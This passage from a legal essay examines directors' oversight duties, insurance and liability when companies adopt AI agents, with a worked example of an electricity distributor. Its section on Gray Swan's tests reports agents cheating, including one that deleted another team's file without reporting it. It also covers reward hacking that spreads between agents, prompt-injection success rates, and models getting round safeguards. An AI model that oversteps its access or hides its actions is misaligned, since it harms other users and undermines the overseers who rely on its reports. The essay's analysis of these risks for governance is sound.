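The other half of the 2025 law protects deals in which directors or controlling shareholders have a personal interest. If most of an adopter's directors own large stakes in the developer, a committee of at least two directors without such stakes can now approve the purchase. The purchase is then safe from a claim that it was unfair, provided the committee knew the important facts, acted in good faith and took reasonable care.

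### Texas and Nevada

Texas went further in May 2025, writing the business judgment rule into statute for listed companies and others that opt in. A shareholder suing their directors must now prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's legal powers, or a knowing violation of law. These companies may also set a minimum shareholding, as high as 3% of the shares, for anyone bringing a derivative suit. At a $40 billion company, 3% would be $1.2 billion of stock. Pension funds could combine their holdings to reach that, but someone like Rosen probably could not.

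Nevada has long required proof of intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law to hold directors or officers liable. The rule applies without a charter clause and, unlike Delaware's exculpation, covers breaches of loyalty.

If a company knowingly broke a law with its AI, shareholders would have a case in Delaware, Texas and Nevada. The states would differ on a claim like the one against Teligent's board, which had no system for hearing about a central risk. Delaware can treat that as bad faith. In Texas or Nevada, the shareholder would have to persuade a judge that never setting up a system was intentional misconduct, and directors who hadn't thought about it would have a good defense.

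A Delaware company can move to either state if its shareholders agree. In February 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court held that the business judgment rule protected TripAdvisor's decision to move to Nevada, because the directors were not trying to escape any existing or threatened claim. A board that moved just after an AI disaster would have more trouble getting that protection.

### Who pays: the company, the insurer, the director

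Suppose an AI agent at a supermarket chain misreads a maintenance schedule and turns off the refrigeration alarms in 300 shops. Customers fall ill, and the chain loses $400 million. A shareholder brings a derivative suit alleging that the directors had no way to hear about the agent's mistakes. The defence costs $10 million, and the directors settle for $90 million.

The company pays first. Delaware lets it advance the directors' legal costs as they arise, and most companies promise to do so. But section 145 of the corporation law does not let the company pay the $90 million in a derivative suit. The directors owe that money to the company, so it would be paying itself. (In a suit by outsiders, including investors who say the company misled them, it can cover settlements and judgments too, as long as the directors acted in good faith. Nevada is more generous and also allows it to cover the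 settlement of a derivative suit.)

The $90 million therefore comes from the D&O insurance, the liability policy that companies buy for their directors and officers. The part called Side A pays when the company cannot. If the chain has $100 million of cover, the insurers can pay the settlement and, after a deductible, the defence costs. This is how Boeing's insurers funded its settlement over the 737 MAX crashes.

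D&O policies normally exclude deliberate fraud and crime, but often only after a final judgment establishes them. Directors who settle avoid such a judgment. Shareholders may also prefer to settle, because if they proved deliberate fraud or crime at trial, they could lose access to the insurance money. These incentives help explain why there are so few rulings after a trial.

Directors' own assets are the last source of payment and are hardly ever used. Black, Cheffins and Klausner (2006), in *Outside Director Liability*, found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside directors of American public companies had paid anything themselves. The best known are Enron and WorldCom, where huge frauds ended in bankruptcy. Even Trans Union's directors paid little, because their insurers covered $10 million of the $23.5 million settlement and the Pritzker family, which had bought the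 company, paid most of the rest.

### Insurers' AI exclusions

The supermarket's directors are comfortable only as long as the insurance covers AI. Since 2025 some insurers have written exclusions for it.

W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion it calls absolute. It applies to D&O insurance, cover for professional mistakes, and cover for people who manage employees' benefit plans. It removes cover for claims arising from "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. Its examples include inadequate AI policies or training and the breach of any duty over how AI is used or contained, which fairly describes what the supermarket's shareholder alleges.

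Verisk, which writes standard forms that many American insurers use, released exclusions for general liability policies, which pay when a business injures somebody or damages their property. The exclusions took effect in January 2026. The broadest one removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and certain other harms, such as defamation, if they arise out of generative AI. Verisk defines generative AI as a system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses", which would include an agent built on a language model.

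Insurers may leave out either form or negotiate its wording. But a company whose policies included both would lose cover for two sets of claims over the same mistake. The general liability insurer would refuse the sick customers' claims, which might ruin the chain. The D&O insurer would refuse the shareholder's claim, and the company could not lawfully pay the $90 million itself, so ten directors would owe $9 million each.

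In practice the shareholder would probably accept much less, because most directors don't have $9 million to spare. Some law firms would not take a case if there were no insurance to pay the claim. An AI exclusion could therefore lead to fewer suits but make each one far more frightening for directors. It would also leave the company with less compensation for its loss.

A D&O policy that doesn't mention AI may still not pay for a claim involving it. Many policies exclude claims for bodily injury, and a broadly worded exclusion might also bar a shareholder suit over food poisoning. Boeing's insurers paid despite the deaths in the crashes, so the exact wording matters a lot. Some companies buy a separate Side A policy with fewer exclusions, and a few specialist insurers now cover AI failures, though their limits are tiny compared with the losses from a catastrophe. A director of the chain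 could ask its broker whether the AI exclusion is in the Side A cover, because the company cannot make up for a gap there.

### What nuclear power has and AI lacks

In the 1950s, insurers also excluded nuclear accidents from ordinary policies, because they could not estimate the risk and feared that one accident would ruin them. Congress responded by passing the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, without which few companies would have built a reactor.

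The act provides two layers of cover. The operator of a large reactor must buy $500 million of insurance from a pool set up by private insurers. If an accident costs more, the operators of the country's some 95 reactors each contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a small surcharge. The law caps liability at the total of the two layers, roughly $16 billion. If that money runs out, Congress has promised to consider what else to do. The money also covers suppliers and anyone else who is legally responsible, so victims need not work out whom to sue. After a serious accident, operators give up most of their defences, including the argument that they were not at fault.

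Suppose a reactor accident does $10 billion of damage. Insurers pay the first $500 million, and the operators of the 95 reactors share the other $9.5 billion, at $100 million per reactor. The operator responsible for the accident loses its reactor but may well survive. If an AI agent at the $5 billion DNA company from the Meta section did the same damage, the company would pay out everything it had, and the victims would still be $5 billion short. No law requires the company to insure, no industry pool would share the loss, and its contract probably limits its claim on the developer to a year's fees.

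The board of a company that adopts AI is therefore accepting a risk that a nuclear company's board can largely transfer to others. In the worst accidents, the company could lose all its assets. The directors need to know how much of a loss would be uninsured, and a broker can tell them that far more precisely than anyone can estimate the chance of a catastrophe. Insurers profit by accepting risks they understand, so if all of a company's insurers exclude a planned use of AI, that suggests they don't understand its risks well enough to cover them, even though an exclusion is not a red flag in the legal sense.

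Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar scheme for AI. The developers of frontier models would be liable for catastrophes up to a limit, regardless of fault, and would have to insure against them. Nobody else would be liable to the victims. This would suit the industry better than a pool of adopters, since there are only a handful of frontier developers and many thousands of customers. But the supermarket chain decided what its agent could switch off, and it would have less reason to decide carefully if it would never have to pay for a catastrophe.

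Critics of Price-Anderson call its cap a subsidy because the public bears any damages above it. The award against TEPCO's directors, since overturned, was about six times what the Price-Anderson system could raise. The act also compensates people outside the plant, but does not protect shareholders from the loss of the reactor or directors from a suit over it. A similar law for AI would make the largest claims against an adopter more manageable, but the adopter's directors would still be accountable for how they had supervised the agent.

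## A worked example: an electricity company and an AI agent

Suppose a Delaware company distributes electricity to 800,000 homes and businesses. It is worth $3 billion, and its charter has the usual exculpation clause. A developer offers it an AI agent built on a frontier model, having warned in its own prospectus that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. The company could use the agent in three ways:

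- Drafting: the agent writes letters, maintenance schedules and reports to the state regulator, and staff check them. This saves $2 million a year.
- Advising: when a line fails, the agent proposes which switches to open and close to restore power, and an engineer approves each step. This saves $12 million a year.
- Acting alone: the agent operates the switches itself, within seconds. This saves $30 million a year, mostly because the control room needs fewer engineers.

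Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, rank uses of AI on the grid in much the same way. They think low-consequence uses, such as customers' energy reports, can be more heavily automated, while high-consequence ones, such as automatic protection of the network, may need a manual fallback. They also note that AI in the electricity sector is not widely regulated. According to the industry site Energy Central, almost all of the grid's mandatory security standards predate generative AI and neither permit nor forbid it.

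Other laws still apply to what the agent does. State laws typically require safe and adequate service, and federal workplace rules forbid a company from re-energising a line until every repair crew has released it. Network safety is therefore a central legal risk for the distributor whether a person or an agent operates the switches, just as food safety was for Blue Bell.

### The questions and the tests

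A careful board would discuss the offer at two meetings about a month apart, so that managers have time to answer questions from the first. The directors could take many of those questions from *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The American and Australian governments' cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, published it in December 2025 with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from five other countries. It advises infrastructure operators that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

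The directors ask:

- What can the agent do that the company's existing software cannot?
- What is the worst it could do with the access it would have, and would the company survive?
- Will the developer tell the company if it discovers that the agent can give bad advice?
- How much of a loss would the contract and the insurance cover?
- Could the engineers still run the network without the agent in three years' time?

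Managers answer in writing. The worst plausible accident is a fire at a large substation, which would cost about $400 million. The company could survive that. The developer agrees to report faults but won't raise the cap on its liability. (A smaller distributor might not get even that much, since Stewart and colleagues point out that small utilities often lack the bargaining power to make suppliers change anything.)

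The company also pays an engineering firm with no stake in the sale to test the agent on a detailed model of the network. The firm simulates 2,000 faults, and the agent proposes a safe plan for 1,988 of them. The other 12 plans, or 0.6%, would have overloaded equipment or endangered a crew. The network has about 5,000 faults a year, so the company should expect about 30 unsafe plans annually.

In the same test, the company's engineers spotted eleven of the twelve. If the agent only advises, two or three unsafe plans a year would get past them, whereas if it acts alone, all thirty would reach the network, where only automatic cut-outs could stop them. Twelve cases are too few to show how reliable the engineers are, and Stewart and colleagues warn that simulations often leave out unusual events. The directors approve the agent as an adviser but refuse to let it act alone.

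### Access, shutdown and reports

The agent works from a copy of the network's data and has no login to the control system. Engineers enter the approved steps themselves, so an outsider who hijacked the agent could mislead an engineer but could not operate a switch directly. The shift supervisor can disconnect the agent at any time without asking anyone. The cybersecurity agencies warn that people who rely on AI can lose the skill of running equipment by hand, so one shift a week works without the agent. The company also keeps enough engineers to work without the agent every day.

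The board decides who will report to it:

| Who reports | What they report | To whom and when |
|---|---|---|
| Head of network operations | Unsafe plans, how many the engineers rejected, and how long they took over each approval | Safety committee, quarterly |
| Internal audit | A fresh check of 200 approved plans by engineers who had not seen them before | Safety committee, twice a year |
| Chief technology officer | The developer's notices about faults and new versions | Safety committee's chair, monthly; at once if serious |
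| Chief executive | Any injury or near miss involving the agent | The whole board, within a day |

The approval times are included because an engineer who used to spend four minutes on each plan and now spends twenty seconds has probably stopped checking them. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* likewise recommends regular reports, often quarterly, and audits or other tests to confirm that the controls exist in practice.

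The directors also agree on what will end their approval. The engineers must disconnect the agent, and the board must decide afresh, after any of these events:

- an injury, or a near miss that endangers a crew;
- more than twelve unsafe plans in a quarter, which is about 1% of the faults;
- a notice from the developer of a serious fault in the version in use.

Managers must also come back to the board before they install a new model, widen the agent's access or cut the control room's staff.

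The company secretary records in the minutes which papers the directors received, their main questions and the answers, the test figures, and why they refused to let the agent act alone. The minutes also record that one director wanted to wait a year. They can be a summary rather than a transcript, and Morrison Foerster suggests covering what the board discussed, asked and ordered. Since Delaware narrowed shareholders' access to company records in 2025, a judge may see little besides the minutes and the board papers.

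Delaware law requires much less than this. In *Stone*, a yearly presentation and a quarterly committee review were enough. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* (2026) argues that AI regulation is too patchy to give directors a minimum they could meet and be sure they had done their duty. But most of the distributor's arrangements would be worth having even if no shareholder could sue, because they make the fire less likely.

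### Gray Swan's test of how often agents cheat

The distributor's board could also ask for published tests of the underlying model. On 1 December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI for safety and security, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public tracker of its results. One of the tracker's 17 tests measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages their results over 25 scenarios.

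*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. An electricity distributor's agent that took the same approach to restoring power quickly might skip confirming that a repair crew had left.

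| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a board learns little from the developer's name. It needs to know which model the agent runs on and whether the developer can replace that model without asking the company. If the salesperson cannot answer, the directors have a good reason to wait.

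The scores are less certain than they look. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to developers. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to look for cheating in its own tests, and treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

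One agent's score may also not predict how a team of agents will behave. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, using 20,111 agents in all. Agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If the distributor planned to use one agent for each of its forty districts, its board should ask for a test of all forty agents working together.

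A model that does well on one test can do badly on another. Gray Swan also measures prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting it, though they cheated more than OpenAI's. Attackers given fifteen attempts succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. The prompt injection test matters more than the cheating test if the agent reads emails from contractors. Neither test involves a power network, so the simulation with its twelve unsafe plans remains the distributor's best evidence.

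### How many boards oversee AI formally

Few boards tell shareholders that they oversee AI. The broadest count is in *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) by ISS, a proxy adviser, which recommends to investors how to vote at shareholder meetings. ISS examined the disclosures of 3,048 American companies and found that 245, or 8%, reported board oversight of AI. About 9% reported an AI policy, and 16% had at least one director with specialised AI skills. ISS saw a "governance vacuum" in energy, utilities and materials, where companies are building AI into physical infrastructure.

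Large companies do better. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, 2026) found that 54% of S&P 100 companies disclosed board oversight of AI in 2025, though only 28% disclosed both oversight and a policy. *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season* (Henderson and Smith, 2026) reports that 37% of S&P 500 companies now cite AI experience for at least one director, up from 11% in 2022.

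All of these figures count what companies disclose, which may be less than what they do. In NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey*, more than 62% of directors said their full boards set aside time to discuss AI. Many boards therefore seem to discuss AI without making anyone responsible for it. Some of those discussions may consist of little more than one slide from management.

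Investors mostly want disclosure and a clear structure for oversight. Glass Lewis, the other large proxy adviser and Wenger's employer, surveyed investors in 2024. Of the American investors, 65% thought every company should clearly disclose how its board oversees AI, and 49% wanted the responsibility written into a committee's charter or a similar document. In its 2026 voting guidelines, quoted by Akin Gump, Glass Lewis asks all companies that develop or use AI to explain the board's role and how directors keep up with the subject. In December 2025 an advisory committee to the SEC recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI, but the SEC does not have to follow the recommendation.

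Directors who ignore these expectations risk little so far. Under its policy since 2025, Glass Lewis considers opposing directors over AI only after poor oversight has materially harmed shareholders. Henderson and Smith report that average support for directors was 96% in 2026, and 97% for those who chair audit, risk or technology committees. The expectations are not law, so falling short of them is not in itself bad faith. They also include nothing specific about catastrophe.

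### How a court would probably rule

Suppose the agent goes wrong. As a drafter, it invents inspection dates in a report to the regulator, and the company pays a $5 million fine. As an adviser or acting alone, it sends power through a substation that cannot carry the load. The substation burns, 200,000 customers lose power for four days in January, and the company loses $400 million. A shareholder sues the directors. The most likely results at the pleading stage are:

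| What the agent did | What the board had done | Likely result | Deciding precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted | Never discussed AI | Dismissed | *Stone*: a bad outcome is not bad faith |
| Advised | Seen one slide | Probably dismissed | SolarWinds: a poor reporting system is still a system |
| Acted alone | Never discussed AI | Uncertain | Blue Bell: the board needs its own way to hear about a central risk |
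| Acted alone | Seen one slide and asked for no reports | Probably goes ahead | Teligent: hearing only what managers choose to mention is not oversight |
| Advised | Held a full review | Dismissed | *Citigroup*: courts do not decide how much business risk is too much |
| Acted alone | Held a full review | Probably dismissed | *Citigroup*, unless the directors knew the plan was illegal |
| Acted alone | Held a full review, then ignored an incident | Probably goes ahead | Regions: delay to protect revenue can be bad faith |

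The drafting case is easy because the AI is not central to the business. Bafus, Bell and Grasso also say in *AI in the Boardroom* that directors' duty to monitor AI applies particularly where AI is a mission-critical risk. The board should already have been hearing about inspections, whoever wrote the reports.

In the second row, management promised on a slide that the agent would restore power 20% faster, and no director asked how often it was wrong. A court might find that grossly negligent, as in *Van Gorkom*, but the exculpation clause protects directors from damages for carelessness. The directors also had a safety committee that received reports on outages and injuries, and an engineer approved every step.

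The board that never discussed AI is harder to judge when the agent acts alone. Managers might have installed the agent as a routine software upgrade. If the safety committee's reports covered switching errors, the directors had a system that could have caught the agent's mistakes. If the reports gave only the average length of outages, a shareholder could argue that the board had no way to learn of a danger to crews and customers. The result might then depend on whether the judge looked for signs that the system was effective, as McCormick did in the Teligent case. A manager who installed the agent without telling the board would be in a worse legal position than the directors, because officers owe the oversight duty too.

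A single slide telling the directors that an agent controls the network may leave them worse off than no discussion at all. A shareholder can more easily argue that they chose not to ask for reports, whereas without the slide the omission looks more like ignorance.

Now suppose that a board carries out the full review, learns of the thirty unsafe plans a year and lets the agent act alone anyway. The directors honestly believe that the automatic cut-outs will prevent most accidents. They have also read the cybersecurity agencies' advice, but it isn't binding, and non-binding guidance did not help the shareholders in the SolarWinds case. A Delaware court would probably protect this decision even though it is a bad one, but an Australian court could find it careless. If the tests had shown that the agent would re-energise lines while crews were working on them, and the directors knew that this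 was illegal, they would have no protection under *Massey*, even in Delaware.

#### The ignored incident

A year after approving the agent as an adviser, the distributor's board holds a second review and lets it operate forty switches alone. In March it re-energises a line that a repair crew has not yet released. The crew had earthed the line, so nobody is hurt. The chief executive tells the board the next day. The directors' own rule requires them to remove the agent's control of the switches, but that would cost $1 million a month, so they decide to leave it running until the end of the financial year. In June it makes the same mistake and two workers die.

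The careful reviews now count against the directors. Breaking a board's own rule is not unlawful in itself, but the minutes prove that the directors had decided in advance what such an incident meant. The March event breached workplace law at their own company and was closely related to the deaths, and they delayed for money. The Regions directors allegedly did something very similar.

Suppose instead that the directors had stopped the agent from controlling the switches in March, paid for a correction and restarted it after new tests. If the correction had failed in June and the same two workers had died, the second Boeing ruling would protect the directors because they had responded to the problem, even if poorly.

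### Is adoption itself a breach?

A shareholder might argue that none of these details matter, because the board should never have bought the agent. The argument has five steps:

1. The board knows that the developer has warned of catastrophe.
2. The warning concerns the product the company is buying.
3. Adopting the product exposes the company to the danger.
4. The directors' oversight duty covers that exposure.
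5. Directors who go ahead regardless are therefore acting in bad faith.

The first premise is sound for this distributor, since its directors read the prospectus.

The second is true of some warnings and doubtful for others. Anthropic's sentence about existential risk concerns "sufficiently advanced" AI, which may not include the agent on sale. Anthropic has also disclosed that current models have broken into outside systems and got round safeguards. Those disclosures are much more relevant to the product, but they describe ordinary accidents and crimes, which a company can guard against. The argument therefore relies on combining the two kinds of warning, because no single warning is both as grave as the first and as relevant as the second.

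The third premise is right about the distributor's own use of the agent, because an agent can burn down a substation if it operates switches but not if it only drafts letters. The premise is mostly wrong about a catastrophe that starts elsewhere, because that would affect the distributor whether or not it had bought the agent.

The fourth premise is unsettled. The duty covers the workplace rules and probably the state's requirement of safe service. *Citigroup* and the SolarWinds case left open whether it covers a $400 million fire in which nobody broke a law. After the ruling on Meta, it doesn't cover harm to the public as such. Where the duty applies, it requires directors to monitor a danger and respond to warnings. A board can do both while using the agent, so the premise could be entirely true without showing that the board had to refuse.

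The last step is the weakest. Directors who study a danger, limit it and accept the remaining risk for the company's benefit are trying to do their duty. If knowing about a grave warning were enough to show bad faith, a hospital's directors would act in bad faith whenever they bought a medicine whose label lists fatal side effects. Directors could also avoid a finding of bad faith by not reading the prospectus.

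The shareholder could reply that extinction is different from other risks because it would kill the shareholders too, and nobody can be loyal to people while risking their lives. This is the shareholder's best reply, and it has some moral force against a developer, but much less against a distributor whose refusal would barely change the chance of extinction. The Meta ruling is a further obstacle, because in Delaware directors serve shareholders only in their role as owners of the company.

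A narrower argument works if the directors know from their own tests that the agent will break the law in its planned use, and they approve that use for the savings. Adoption itself is then a breach, and the shareholder would rely on the company's test results and would not need the developer's warning.
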